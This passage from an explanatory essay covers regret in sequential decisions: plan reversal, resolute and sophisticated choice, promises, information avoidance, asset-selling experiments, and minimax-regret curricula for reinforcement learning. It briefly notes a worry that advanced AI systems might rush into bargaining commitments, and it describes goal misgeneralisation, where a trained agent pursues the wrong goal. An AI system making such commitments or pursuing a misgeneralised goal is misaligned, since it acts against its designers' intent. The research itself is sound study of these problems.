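The set is rectangular if it contains every prior the agent can build this way, and if every prior in it gives each message some chance of arriving.

The condition works because the worst case for a whole plan is then made up of the worst cases after each message. For every plan,

worst regret before = max over p in P of [p(E) · worst regret after E + p(not E) · worst regret after not E].

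Halpern and Leung call this property separability. It restores the split into two brackets that kept the agent with one prior from abandoning its plan, and it always holds when the set contains only one prior. It fails for the bet on heads, where the left side is 0.50 and the right side is ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1.

To be rectangular, the agent's set of priors must include one that combines q = 1 after a match with q = 0 after a mismatch. Under this prior, both coins show heads if they match, and only the first shows heads if they don't, so the fair coin is certain to show heads. Reversing the two values gives a prior under which it is certain to show tails. With both priors included, the fair coin's probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 before the agent has heard anything. Each bet then has a worst expected regret of 1, so the agent plans to take the 0.45 and later does so.

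The agent is now consistent, but only by treating a coin it knows to be fair as if it knew nothing about it. It gives up a bet worth 0.50 for a sum worth 0.45, and it has to do this only because of the message it expects. If it were going to learn only how the second coin landed, the fair coin would keep its probability of one half in every combination and the agent could bet. Its beliefs about the fair coin must therefore depend on what it expects to be told.

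One defence is that the set of priors, as Hayashi describes it, expresses both the agent's beliefs and its attitude to anticipated regret, so an agent might enlarge the set for the sake of consistency without really doubting the coin. That makes the enlargement less absurd, but the agent still forgoes the better bet. Halpern and Leung extend the condition to weighted priors, but admit that the condition often fails in practice.

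### Why one cause cannot offset the other

In many real plans, the agent loses options and gains information at the same time. Hayashi gives the example of an investor who owns a share and must sell it by the end of the second period. In the first period, the price rises by 5 or falls by 7. After a rise, it next goes up by 14 or down by 4, and after a fall, up by 11 or down by 9. The investor follows Savage's rule. His best plan is to hold the share through the first period, then keep it after a rise or sell it after a fall. The largest regret under this plan is 11. If the price falls, selling gives him a loss of 7, while holding ends in either a gain of 4 or a loss of 16. The largest regret is now 11 for selling and 9 for holding, so he keeps the share he had planned to sell.

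He abandons the plan because he no longer counts the chance he had to sell at the start and break even, not because of the news of the fall. If he still counted that chance, the benchmark after two falls would be 0 instead of −7. The largest regret would then be 16 for holding and 11 for selling, so he would sell as planned.

The two causes can also work against each other. In the coin example, suppose the agent must give up the bet on tails before it hears the message. If the coins then match, it compares a bet on heads with 0.45 for certain. The benchmark is still 1 if the coin shows heads, but only 0.45 if it shows tails, because the agent can no longer win on tails. The worst expected regret is now 0.45 for the bet and 0.55 for the sure sum. Giving up the bet on tails has therefore cancelled the effect of the message, and the agent bets on heads as it planned.

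Hayashi proves that the two effects cannot always cancel in an agent that considers only the options still open to it and the states that are still possible. For such an agent never to reverse a plan, its choices must not change because of information alone or because it loses options that it was not going to take. Both conditions are necessary because the agent must keep to its plan in every decision problem it might face. In some problems, such as the original coin example, all the options remain available until the message arrives, so there is no loss of options to offset the effect of the information. In others, options disappear and the agent learns nothing that could compensate.

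Hayashi applies the second test to a broad family of rules that combine the regrets in each state into a single score, including minimax expected regret and the rule that raises regret to a power. Within that family, only expected utility maximisation with a single prior passes. So an agent that never reverses its plans must maximise expected utility at every decision after the first. Regret can still affect the first decision, unless the problem has an opening stage at which the agent learns nothing.

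Halpern and Leung avoid this conclusion by giving up the assumption that the agent looks only forward. Their agent keeps its lost options in the benchmark and has a rectangular set of priors, so it can minimise regret without ever reversing a plan. Hayashi acknowledges that looking back in this way might restore consistency, but does not pursue the idea. A regret-sensitive agent with several priors must therefore either remember everything it has given up and adjust its priors to suit the messages it expects, or accept that it will sometimes abandon a plan.

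### A search that stops early

The coin example relies on a strange message, but ordinary search can have a similar effect. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2026) studies an agent that opens boxes one at a time, paying a cost for each, and may stop whenever it likes. Each box contains either a prize or nothing. The model represents someone searching a long list of products for one that suits them. The agent does not know how likely a prize is, or whether an empty box is evidence about the others. It measures regret against what it would have got if it had known the contents of every box, and chooses the search plan that minimizes its largest expected regret. The plan may leave some decisions to chance.

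Suppose there are three boxes, a prize is worth 10 and each box costs 2 to open. Auster and Che show that the worst case always involves at most one prize, because extra prizes only make it easier to find one. If all boxes cost the same, the agent's best plan is to start searching with some probability Q and, once it has started, to open boxes in random order until it finds a prize or runs out of boxes. Its expected regret is as follows:

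- *No prize.* Searching wastes 6, so the expected regret is 6Q.
- *One prize.* Not searching forgoes 8, which is the prize minus the cost of opening the right box. Searching costs 4 on average, which is 2 more than necessary. The expected regret is 8 · (1 − Q) + 2Q.

The larger of the two is smallest at Q = 2/3, where both equal 4. So the agent starts searching with probability 2/3 and intends to finish the search.

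If the agent opens a box and finds nothing, its original plan is to continue with certainty. But if it recalculates the best plan for the two remaining boxes, it gets 4Q for no prize and 8 · (1 − Q) + Q for one prize. These are equal at Q = 8/11, so it stops with a probability of about 27%. If it continues and finds the second box empty too, the same calculation for the last box gives a 20% probability of stopping.

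Auster and Che call this agent naive because it does not foresee that it will go back on its plan after each empty box. It planned to open all three boxes with a probability of about 67% if there is no prize, but the actual probability is about 39%. By the standard it started with, its largest expected regret rises from 4 to about 5.1, because it too often gives up before it reaches the prize.

At the start, the one-in-three chance of not searching protected the agent against searching in vain. Once the search begins, that protection is gone and the agent wants a new one. Auster and Che explain the change in terms of beliefs. The original plan is best for an agent that assigns probability one half to there being a prize, equally likely to be in any of the boxes. After one empty box, that agent would lower the probability to 0.4 and continue. But an agent that recalculates also picks a new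 least favourable belief, in which the probability of a prize is only about 0.36, and this gives it no reason to prefer continuing to stopping.

The reversals depend on the agent allowing for every possible relation between the boxes. Auster and Che also consider an agent that knows each box has the same, independent chance of holding a prize, but does not know what that chance is. With the same numbers, its best plan is to open the first box with a probability of about 76%, the second with 78% and the third with 80%, as long as it has found nothing. The least favourable belief is always that a box holds a prize with a probability of 20%, which makes the expected prize equal to the cost of opening the box. Because this belief does not change during the search, the agent agrees with its plan at every stage, as an agent with a single prior would.

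### Regret about choices already made

An agent that keeps lost options in its benchmark has to know what they would have brought. This is simple in the exam example, because the lost plan specifies what the student would have done on both days. It is harder when a lost option would have led to further choices. Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, imagine someone who studied economics instead of philosophy and now has to choose a career. This person's regret about the degree depends on the career they would have chosen after studying philosophy. Halpern and Leung would compare the economist's result with that of the best complete plan in hindsight. Krähmer and Stone compare it with the result of what this person would have done after the other degree, which is usually a less demanding benchmark.

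Working that out involves a regress, because the imagined philosopher also cares about regret and would have chosen a career partly by comparing it with the one they would have had as an economist. Krähmer and Stone treat the economist and the philosopher as two possible selves playing a game. In a *regret equilibrium*, each self makes its best choice, given correct beliefs about what the other would do.

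How much an agent regrets an early choice depends on the final results, so its later choices can still change that regret. Suppose someone has invested in a risky project instead of a safe one, and then receives bad news about it. If they abandon the project, they are certain to regret having chosen it. If they continue, it may still turn out better than the safe one. This gives them a reason to continue that is separate from the money they can now expect to make.

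As in Krähmer and Stone's account of Ellsberg's two urns, the agent's benchmark is its final estimate of what the other option would have brought. Here, each further unit of shortfall also hurts more than the one before. As a result, it prefers not to find out exactly what it missed. For example, an investor chose fund A over fund B and lost $2,000. She hears that B made a gain, which is equally likely to have been $1,000 or $3,000. She now has a small further sum to invest, and each fund will perform as it did before. Suppose her regret is the square of the shortfall, in thousands of dollars:

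- *She stays with A.* She never learns B's exact gain, so she compares her loss with the estimate of $2,000. The shortfall is 4 and its square is 16.
- *She switches to B.* She discovers that the shortfall was either 3 or 5. The average of the squares is 17.

If the new sum is small enough and she cares enough about regret, she puts it into the fund she knows will lose, even though switching would make her more money. Krähmer and Stone prove more generally that when the second decision matters little compared with the first and the agent minds regret enough, there is a regret equilibrium in which it repeats its first choice despite bad news. The effect disappears if the agent will find out what it missed regardless of what it chooses.

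Krähmer and Stone point to experiments that Orit Tykocinski and Thane Pittman published in 1998. People who had missed an attractive opportunity tended to turn down a similar one that was less attractive but still worth having. They did so less often when they would be reminded of the missed opportunity anyway. Krähmer and Stone say the experiments don't match the model exactly, because the participants already knew what they had missed. The participants seem to have been avoiding a reminder rather than new information.

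When the second decision matters as much as the first, the agent may instead switch to the option it turned down before, because this brings its total result closer to what it would have had if it had chosen that option the first time. Krähmer and Stone describe this as making up for missed opportunities. The agent's beliefs about itself can also affect its behavior. A lawyer who believes she would have worked hard as a consultant has an extra reason to work hard as a lawyer, because she would otherwise compare badly with the successful consultant she might have been.

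The investor who stays with the losing fund is not reversing a plan. Her fault is the opposite of the searching agent's, since she holds to her course when the evidence favours a change. She has one prior and the same utility function at both dates, so she would have approved of her stubbornness from the beginning, provided her beliefs about what she would have done otherwise stay the same. A game can have more than one equilibrium, and an agent that switched from one set of beliefs about its other selves to another could drop a plan without losing an option or learning anything about the world. Krähmer and Stone assume that the agent keeps the beliefs it started with. They acknowledge that it could never check them against experience, because nobody observes what they would have done had they chosen differently.

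## How such an agent can bind itself, and how it treats promises

An agent that can foresee abandoning its plan can choose a different plan, pay to remove the option it would later switch to, or stick to its original decision.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Suppose an agent follows Savage's minimax regret rule and measures regret only against the options it still has. It must first accept or turn down h. If it turns h down, it then chooses between f and g.

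| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret at the start | Largest regret once h is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| g | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| h | 1 | 10 | 7 | – |

At the start, the best plan is to turn down h and take f. Once h is gone, the agent prefers g.

- *A naive agent* does not see this coming. It turns down h, intending to take f, and ends up with g, which was the worst of the three by its original standard.
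- *A sophisticated agent* knows that it would never get as far as taking f. Its real choice is between h and g, so it accepts h.
- *A resolute agent* turns down h and takes f, because that was the plan.

The sophisticated agent's regrets at the start make f better than h by 1. It would therefore also give up anything less than 1 to have someone remove g, whereas the resolute agent gets f without giving up anything.

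### The case for resolute choice

The economist Robert Strotz, who described sophisticated choice in 1956, doubted that an agent could stick to such a plan without some device to bind it. The philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina later argued that it could do so without one. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997) sets out the method they defend. The agent lists every complete plan, works out the chances of each outcome under each plan, picks the plan it likes best and follows it to the end, which means giving up consequentialism.

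Machina's best-known example shows why someone might want to give up the assumption that only the future matters. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick a child herself. She says heads means Abigail, and the coin lands heads. Benjamin then asks for another toss, pointing out that she prefers tossing a coin to simply giving Abigail the treat. If only the future matters, he is right, and Abigail could make the same argument if he won the next toss. A resolute mother gives Abigail the treat because Benjamin has already had his chance.

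Wakker acknowledges one drawback, which is that the agent's current decision depends on everything that might have happened but did not. Machina suggests ignoring events so old that they no longer bear on the future.

A deeper objection is that a resolute agent acts against its present ranking. With h gone, the agent in the table ranks g above f, and it is hard to see why it should take f because of a ranking it no longer has. Wakker's answer is that the conflict comes from working out the present ranking in the wrong way. In his example, a fair coin decides which choice the agent faces:

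- After heads, it chooses between X (an even chance of $112 or nothing), Y (an even chance of $100 or nothing) and Z ($40 for certain).
- After tails, it chooses between A (an even chance of $100 or nothing) and B ($40 for certain).

The agent uses decision weights like those in prospect theory, which give these values to its six plans:

| | and A after tails | and B after tails |
|---|---|---|
| X after heads | 26.0 | 25.6 |
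| Y after heads | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Z after heads | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The best plan is X after heads and A after tails. Suppose the coin lands heads and we ask how the agent ranks Y and Z. The usual method, which Wakker calls committed updating, holds the rest of the plan fixed at A. Y then beats Z by 24.2 to 23.9. Under his own method, strategic updating, each option gets the value of the best plan that contains it:

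value of R after heads = max over C of V(R, C), where C is what the agent would have done after tails.

Z now beats Y by 25.7 to 24.2. The agent would also choose Z if X had never been available, since its best plan would then be Z and B. Wakker proves that the option a resolute agent chooses always comes first in the strategically updated ranking. An agent that ranks its options this way never has to act against its ranking.

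His answer has an awkward consequence. Suppose an agent prefers a coin flip between X and Y to having either for certain, and the coin has landed heads. The agent can take X and value it as highly as the coin flip, on the grounds that it would have taken Y after tails. It never has to keep that promise, because the coin did not land tails. Wakker expects some readers to find such "vacuous promises" irrelevant. He replies that this intuition is consequentialist and that anyone who accepts resolute choice has given it up, but he also allows that his result may count against resolute choice. The mother's plan seems less empty because she announced it and Benjamin could have won.

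Wakker also assumes that an option's value does not depend on what else is on the menu, but for many regret-sensitive agents it does. Removing X would change their benchmark as well as their plans, so the test with X removed does not settle how they should rank Y and Z. A simpler remedy is for the agent in the first table to keep h in its benchmark, as Halpern and Leung recommend. The largest regret is then still 6 for f and 8 for g, so the agent takes f, as a resolute agent would, but has no conflict to overcome.

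### Commitments made before thinking of everything

A resolute agent's choices can only be as good as its prior. This problem came up in a debate about updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior, as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make. Suppose Alice threatens to retaliate if Bob steals from her. If he steals anyway, retaliating would only leave her worse off, so under standard game theory she should let it go. An updateless Alice retaliates, because being someone who carries out such threats makes theft unlikely.

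In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an agent should do if it later thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to it. They worry that advanced AI systems might rush into commitments to gain a bargaining advantage. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against an opponent who moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. Each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and both do badly, with Alice getting −10. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, a normal opponent swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when the opponent dares, the opponent dares and she gets −1. She therefore commits to daring.

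Then the opponent dares. Alice now realises that some opponents dare no matter what she does. If the prior probability of such an opponent is p, always daring is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she should have planned to swerve if p is more than 1/10. A *closed-minded* agent ignores this discovery and dares. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If Alice thinks she should have given the two kinds of opponent equal probability, she swerves, because under that prior swerving loses 1 and always daring loses 5 on average.

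A normal opponent that knows Alice is open-minded can exploit this by daring, just to make her consider that some opponents aren't normal. She then swerves and gets −1, when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they would rather be exploited occasionally. Critics reply that any way out of a commitment makes it less valuable, because opponents respond to what the agent will actually do. That is true against normal opponents, but Alice no longer believes that all opponents are normal.

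It is less clear what prior the agent should have had. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (2022) finds that becoming aware of new possibilities constrains an agent's beliefs considerably less than new evidence does. An agent that wants to escape a commitment may therefore find a defensible prior under which the commitment no longer binds it. Macé and colleagues suggest settling the principles for choosing priors separately, but do not say what those principles should be.

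For a regret-sensitive agent, it matters why the plan has lost its appeal. The agent choosing between f and g has learned nothing new, because it knew from the start that h would be gone by its second choice. Alice's original plan, by contrast, didn't account for something that would have changed it, so the fact that she once thought it best is a much weaker reason to carry it out.

### When fewer options are better

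A sophisticated agent removes options because it fears it will choose them. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, describes an agent that removes options it would never choose. It picks a menu first and an option from the menu later, before it knows which state is true. It values a menu M at

V(M) = max over f in M of the expected value of [u(f) − K · (best utility on M in that state − u(f))].

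K is the strength of the agent's regret. Suppose two states are equally likely, and two opposite bets each pay 1 in one state and 0 in the other. With K = 0.5, a menu with just one of the bets is worth 0.5. A menu with both has the same expected payoff, but whichever bet the agent takes, half the time it has a regret of 1. The menu is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent would pay to have one of the bets removed.

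It may even prefer a menu that leaves out its favourite option. In Sarver's restaurant example, a diner does not know whether she will be in the mood for beef or chicken, and the two moods are equally likely. Beef is worth 4 to her if she is in the mood for beef and 2 if she is not, while chicken is worth 4 if she is in the mood for chicken and 1 if she is not. A beef-only restaurant is therefore worth 3 to her, a chicken-only one 2.5, and one that serves both 3 − K. If K is greater than 0.5, she prefers the chicken-only restaurant to the one that serves both, even though she would order beef there.

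Because the penalty is proportional to regret, it affects only the agent's choices between menus. The axiom behind this, which Sarver calls dominance, is that if an agent would rather commit to p than to q, adding q to a menu that already contains p never improves the menu. The agent's preferences satisfy dominance and versions of the usual expected-utility axioms exactly when the formula represents those preferences.

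The agent may still regret its choice of menu. Sarver interprets the formula as measuring only the additional regret from choosing within the menu. But the agent gains nothing by discarding a bet if that bet stays in its benchmark, because one bet alone is then also worth 0.25. Keeping lost options in the benchmark protects an agent's plans but removes this reason for limiting its options.

Elation pulls in the other direction. Pennesi (2021), in *Between commitment and flexibility*, adds a term for the pleasure of having done better than the worst option on the menu. A menu's value is then

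expected utility − γ · (expected regret) + θ · (expected elation),

where γ plays the same part as Sarver's K and θ measures how much the agent enjoys elation. With the two opposite bets, the agent's elation is 1 whenever it wins. If γ is 0.5, having both bets is worth 0.25 + 0.5θ, so the agent wants both if θ is also above 0.5.

An agent with enough elation may want its menu to include options that it would be foolish to choose. In a version of Pennesi's vaccine example, a pays 10 or 0, b pays 0 or 8, and c pays −2 or 8, and the two states are again equally likely. The agent would choose a, and c is never better than b. But if c is on the menu and the first state occurs, an agent that chose a has avoided −2 instead of 0. Adding c therefore raises the menu's value by θ and leaves regret unchanged.

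The same agent may refuse expert help. An expert who already knew the state could choose for it and bring it an average of 9, but choosing between a and b for itself is worth 5 − 4γ + 5θ, which is more than 9 if γ is 0.5 and θ is above 1.2. Pennesi also applies the model to people who buy a monthly gym pass and hardly ever go. They may have bought the pass for the pleasure of getting their money's worth on the days they went, though economists often conclude that they naively expected to exercise more. Finding out whether an agent is naive would require asking what it expected to do.

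### Not wanting to know

An agent can also limit its regret by avoiding information. In *Regret and Information Avoidance* (Wang 2023), the agent commits to a menu, may receive information, and then chooses from that menu. Information helps with the final choice but may reveal that another menu would have been better.

Wang's example is a student who must choose between a degree in economics and one in computer science. The job market will be in one of two equally likely states:

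| Job | Degree it requires | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| banking | economics | 110 | 60 |
| consulting | economics | 100 | 90 |
| software engineering | computer science | 130 | 50 |

She studies economics. If she learns the state when she graduates, she can go into banking in state 1 and consulting in state 2, which is worth 100 on average. But in state 1 she also learns that a computer science degree would have brought her 20 more, so her expected value is 100 − 10K. If she doesn't learn the state, she goes into consulting, which is worth 95, and has no reason to think she chose the wrong degree. If K is greater than 0.5, she prefers not to learn the state.

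If her college had offered only economics, the information would have caused Wang's student no regret and she would have wanted it. The best arrangement in the example, worth 110, is a double degree, which keeps all three jobs open until she knows the state. Regret is her reason for wanting fewer options before the information arrives and more afterwards.

In Pennesi's model, information that arrives before the choice never makes the agent worse off, because the agent compares its result with the best and worst results possible in the true state, whatever it has learned. The student in Wang's model compares her degree with the one that looks best given what she knows, so information can raise her benchmark. Wang's assumption better fits psychologists' long-standing observation that people who have made a choice look for information that supports it and avoid information that contradicts it.

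### Two promises

It would be natural to expect an agent that dreads regret to keep its word. Suppose keeping a promise is worth 100 for certain, and the agent compares options with Q(r) = r + r²/100 for positive r. It considers breaking the promise in two different situations:

| | Modest temptation | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the promise gains | 30 (probability 80%) | 800 (probability 10%) |
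| Breaking the promise loses | 110 (probability 20%) | 90 (probability 90%) |
| Expected value favours | breaking it, by 2 | keeping it, by 1 |
| Regret-weighted score for breaking it | 0.8 × 39 = 31.2 | 0.1 × 7,200 = 720 |
| Regret-weighted score for keeping it | 0.2 × 231 = 46.2 | 0.9 × 171 = 153.9 |

With the modest temptation, an expected utility maximiser breaks its promise and the regret-averse agent keeps it. With the long shot, the maximiser keeps its promise and the regret-averse agent breaks it. In both cases, the regret-averse agent is swayed by a rare but large difference between the outcomes of its options. In the first, this is the loss it might suffer by breaking its word, and in the second, the fortune it might miss by keeping it. Regret aversion therefore doesn't make the agent loyal in general, and anyone relying on its promise would need to know what it might be offered.

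Being resolute does not make the agent keep its promise if it foresaw the long shot when it made the promise, because its own ranking already favored a plan to break the promise if that offer came up. If the agent had never conceived of the offer, it keeps its word if it is closed-minded but may not if it is open-minded. To make reliable promises, the agent must place some value on keeping its word, beyond the payoffs it compares.

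### What the agent will find out

The result for the long shot also depends on feedback. Cerrone, Feri and Neary (2023), in *Ignorance is bliss*, assume that an agent cannot regret an outcome it never learns about. If it takes a safe option, and φ is the probability that it finds out what the risky one would have paid, its utility when the risky option would have done better is

u(safe) − φ · κ · (u(risky) − u(safe)),

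where κ is the strength of its regret.

To apply this idea to the long shot, we have to separate Q into its parts. Suppose the squared term is all regret, with no rejoicing. Breaking the promise is worth 99 on average, minus an expected regret of 0.9 × 81 = 72.9, which leaves 26.1. Keeping it is worth 100 − 0.1 × 6,400 = −540 if the agent always finds out what it missed, and 100 if it never does. An agent that never finds out therefore keeps its promise, although the payoffs and their probabilities are the same in both cases. If the chance of finding out is more than about 11.5%, the agent breaks the promise.

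Ignorance is less effective if the agent also enjoys rejoicing. If half of the squared term is regret and half is rejoicing, the agent anticipates the pleasure of breaking its word and winning, which raises the value of breaking it to about 383. Keeping the promise without feedback is still worth only 100. Even if rejoicing makes up just over a tenth of the squared term, ignorance is no longer enough to make the agent keep its promise.

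Other people's choices can show an agent what it gave up, and so expose it to regret. In one of Cerrone and colleagues' examples, Anne orders the reliable spaghetti and never finds out how good the risotto was, unless her friend Barry orders it. If he does, she may as well order it too. The risky choice can therefore spread among regret-averse people, even if each would choose the safe option when alone. Promise-breaking could spread in the same way, because if several agents have made the same promise and one breaks it, the others may learn what they are missing, which gives them a reason to break theirs.

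Cerrone and colleagues tested a simpler version. Participants chose between a sure sum and a lottery. Those who took the sum and then made a small effort to avoid learning the lottery's result counted as regret-averse. They were later paired with a partner and could remain ignorant only if both chose to. Of the regret-averse participants who believed their partner would avoid the result, 92% did the same, while 43% of those who believed their partner would look chose to look too. This supports the idea that people adjust to what they expect to find out, but most still tried to avoid the result when they expected their partner to reveal it. Some participants may have assumed that their partner would do whatever they themselves wanted to do.

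### Selling at the right moment

Experiments on when to sell an asset test whether people stick to a plan as prices change. An expected utility maximiser usually plans to sell the first time the price reaches a certain level. In *Too Proud to Stop*, Viefers and Strack (2014) showed that an agent that regrets missing the highest price so far plans to sell at the same level or a lower one, because waiting might give it a higher peak to regret. If it carries out the plan, its choices match those of an expected utility maximiser with a suitable utility function.

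A regret-averse agent and an expected utility maximiser with the same plan can act differently after missing a sale. Suppose both mean to sell at 90, but the price jumps to 95 and falls back to 92 before either acts. The expected utility maximiser sells at 92. The regret-averse agent has already missed 95, and waiting adds no regret unless the price sets a new record. It therefore waits for 95, as long as that is below the price at which it would sell if it felt no regret. A standing order to sell at 90 would have prevented this delay.

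Viefers and Strack had 44 participants play 65 rounds each. In every round, a price started at 40 and rose or fell by about 6% twice a second, with a 0.7% chance at each step that the round would end and the asset become worthless. Participants received the selling price minus 40. In only about a quarter of the 1,279 sales, the participant sold the first time the price reached the selling price. In 58% of sales, the participant sold below an earlier peak, though rarely by more than two or three steps.

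Some of these participants may have aimed for the peak but reacted too slowly. Viefers and Strack therefore estimated a model that allowed for inattention and random error, and found that adding regret explained the choices better. But the average weight on regret was only about 0.10, and it was close to zero for at least a quarter of participants. In the published version, Strack and Viefers (2021) conclude that many but not all participants were reluctant to sell below the past peak.

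The participants could watch the price after they had sold, so they might also have minded missing later peaks. In that case, their benchmark would have been the highest price in the whole round. They couldn't change that price, so a proportional regret penalty would not have affected when they sold. The regret explanation therefore works only if they cared mainly about prices they had already seen.

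In *Dynamic Regret Avoidance*, Fioretti, Vostroknutov and Coricelli (2022) had 154 participants each trade in 48 markets that lasted 50 periods. Participants had to buy in period 15 and could sell at any time after that. In half of the markets they knew they would see the remaining prices after they sold, and in the other half they knew they would not. Fioretti and colleagues conclude that when later prices stayed hidden, the only regret that affected sales was about past peaks. When participants knew they would see later prices, they also tried to avoid regret about future peaks, and their attention shifted between past and future peaks as the relative sizes of the two regrets changed.

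Expecting to see later prices clearly weakened the effect of past peaks on participants' decisions, but it is less certain that it made them more afraid of missing a future peak. In an online appendix analysis that accounts for risk attitudes, Fioretti and colleagues find that a higher past peak made participants more likely to hold on to the asset, and that this effect was about a third weaker when they were going to see later prices. The expected future peak mattered more when participants were going to see later prices, but the difference was only marginally significant, and the expected peak had some effect even when later prices would stay hidden.

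## Regret as the objective of a designed agent

The designer of an artificial agent can decide what part regret plays in its objective, whereas people who sell too late cannot choose how much they mind missing the peak price. Learning theorists also use "regret" to measure an algorithm's performance, and engineers use it to choose an agent's training environments. Neither use requires the agent's utility function to include forgone outcomes. The designer has to add them.

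### Regret as a score

Suppose a learning algorithm takes one action in each of a series of rounds. Its regret is the total reward that the best fixed policy would have earned, judged in hindsight, minus the total that the algorithm did earn:

regret = max over fixed policies π of Σ r_t(π) − Σ r_t(a_t), summed over all rounds t,

where a_t is the action the algorithm took in round t. If nothing the algorithm does affects the rewards on offer, the first term is a constant, and minimising regret is the same as maximising reward.

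An algorithm can do well by this measure without being averse to regret. *Attention and Regret* (Vaeth, 2026) gives the example of regret matching, a learning method that picks each action with probability proportional to its past regret. An agent in pairwise regret theory does not randomise like this.

An algorithm that minimises regret may not maximise its reward when the environment reacts to what it does. Suppose the algorithm plays 100 rounds of a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the algorithm's previous move.

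| Policy | Points earned | Regret, taking the opponent's moves as fixed | Regret, allowing for how the opponent would have replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

The usual definition of regret takes the opponent's moves as fixed. An algorithm that always cooperates earns 300 points but has a regret of 200, because defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. An algorithm that always defects has no regret, because defecting is the best reply to the moves it provoked. A designer who wants the 300 points needs the measure in the last column, which treats how the opponent replies as part of the state.

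### Regret for choosing training environments

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from a reward signal. In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed using regret to choose the environments, or levels, in which the agent practises. A "teacher" program looks for levels where the best possible policy would earn much more than the student agent does. The student tries to maximise its reward on the levels it gets.

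Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked whether training an agent to minimise its maximum regret prevents goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one of their environments, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well as one that has learned to go to the cheese.

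Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training levels, and a mouse that heads for the corner loses 0.8 of a possible reward of 1 on those levels. Its average loss in training is 0.008, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce this mouse. But its regret on those levels is 0.8, so a teacher that selects for high regret will keep choosing them until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

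Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both results. In the proof for regret, the policy can see which level it is in, so the best policy has no regret on any level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy trained to within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, and on any mixture of levels it meets later. If training covers every level, maximising reward and minimising worst-case regret also have the same perfect solution, though they allow different imperfect ones.

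A teacher that chose mazes for low reward instead of high regret might fill the training with mazes in which no mouse can reach the cheese. Such mazes give no guidance because every option does badly, as with the delivery robot's bankrupt client. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that guarding against the lowest expected reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal.

Their experiments used three simulated grid-worlds: the corner maze, one in which the cheese usually sits on a dish, and one in which the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels in the third usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of levels that separated the right goal from the wrong one ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at zero and 100%.

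- *Random sampling*, the standard method, produced mice with the wrong goal until these levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key mazes. In the dish maze, 1% was enough.
- *Regret-based teachers* all produced the right behaviour in the corner maze at 1%, and some did so at lower shares.
- *The most flexible teacher*, which also edits levels to make new ones, succeeded in all three environments at every share above zero when it knew the exact regret.

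Exact regrets came from a program that solved each maze, but such a program is rarely possible outside simple simulations. Without it, the teacher estimated regret as the highest reward the student had ever earned on a level minus the student's current average. With this estimate, the flexible teacher did worse than random sampling in the key maze. The student seldom earned a high reward by chance on levels with few chests, so the teacher underestimated how much the student could improve. The method also needs a reward signal that is correct in rare levels, and it cannot find those levels if sampling and editing never produce them.

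*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) treats the misestimation of regret as a fundamental challenge for this kind of training, because it can draw the teacher towards tasks where the agent fails only through randomness. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues looked for a better estimate in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). They give the example of a maze in which a locked door blocks the only route, so the agent must fetch a key first. Random generation produces few such mazes, and the usual estimates give them low scores because the agent hardly ever succeeds. Mead and colleagues instead look for attempts in which the agent's prospects were good at some point and then got worse. Their estimate improved every training method they tried, most of all in large environments when the teacher built each maze as the student explored it.

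An impossible level can look like a hard one under their estimate, so they give a score of zero to any level the student has never solved. This rule also excludes solvable levels that the student has not solved yet.

Other researchers have stopped estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, which is p(1 − p) for a student that succeeds with probability p, and is highest when the student succeeds half the time. This avoids impossible levels, but it may not help when the student has learned the wrong goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner rarely succeeds when the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels score close to zero even though their regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied learnability in this context.

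### Why a designer might instil regret

In all of these methods, only the teacher uses regret. Vaeth's model gives a reason to make the agent care about regret too. A designer wants an agent to think carefully before it chooses, but the agent gives outcomes too little weight compared with the effort of thinking. In Vaeth's main interpretation, the designer is a parent and the agent is an impatient child. The designer cannot see how hard the agent thinks, does not know exactly how biased it is, and can only attach an emotional reward or penalty to each combination of action and state.

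Suppose there are two actions, and one is better by d in a given state. The agent picks the better one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β · Q(d) / λ)),

where β, at most 1, is the weight it gives to outcomes, λ is the cost of thinking, and Q(d) is the gap between the actions once emotions count. A designer who knew β would set Q(d) = d/β, which exactly offsets the bias. Such a Q is a straight line, so it amounts to raising every reward in the same proportion.

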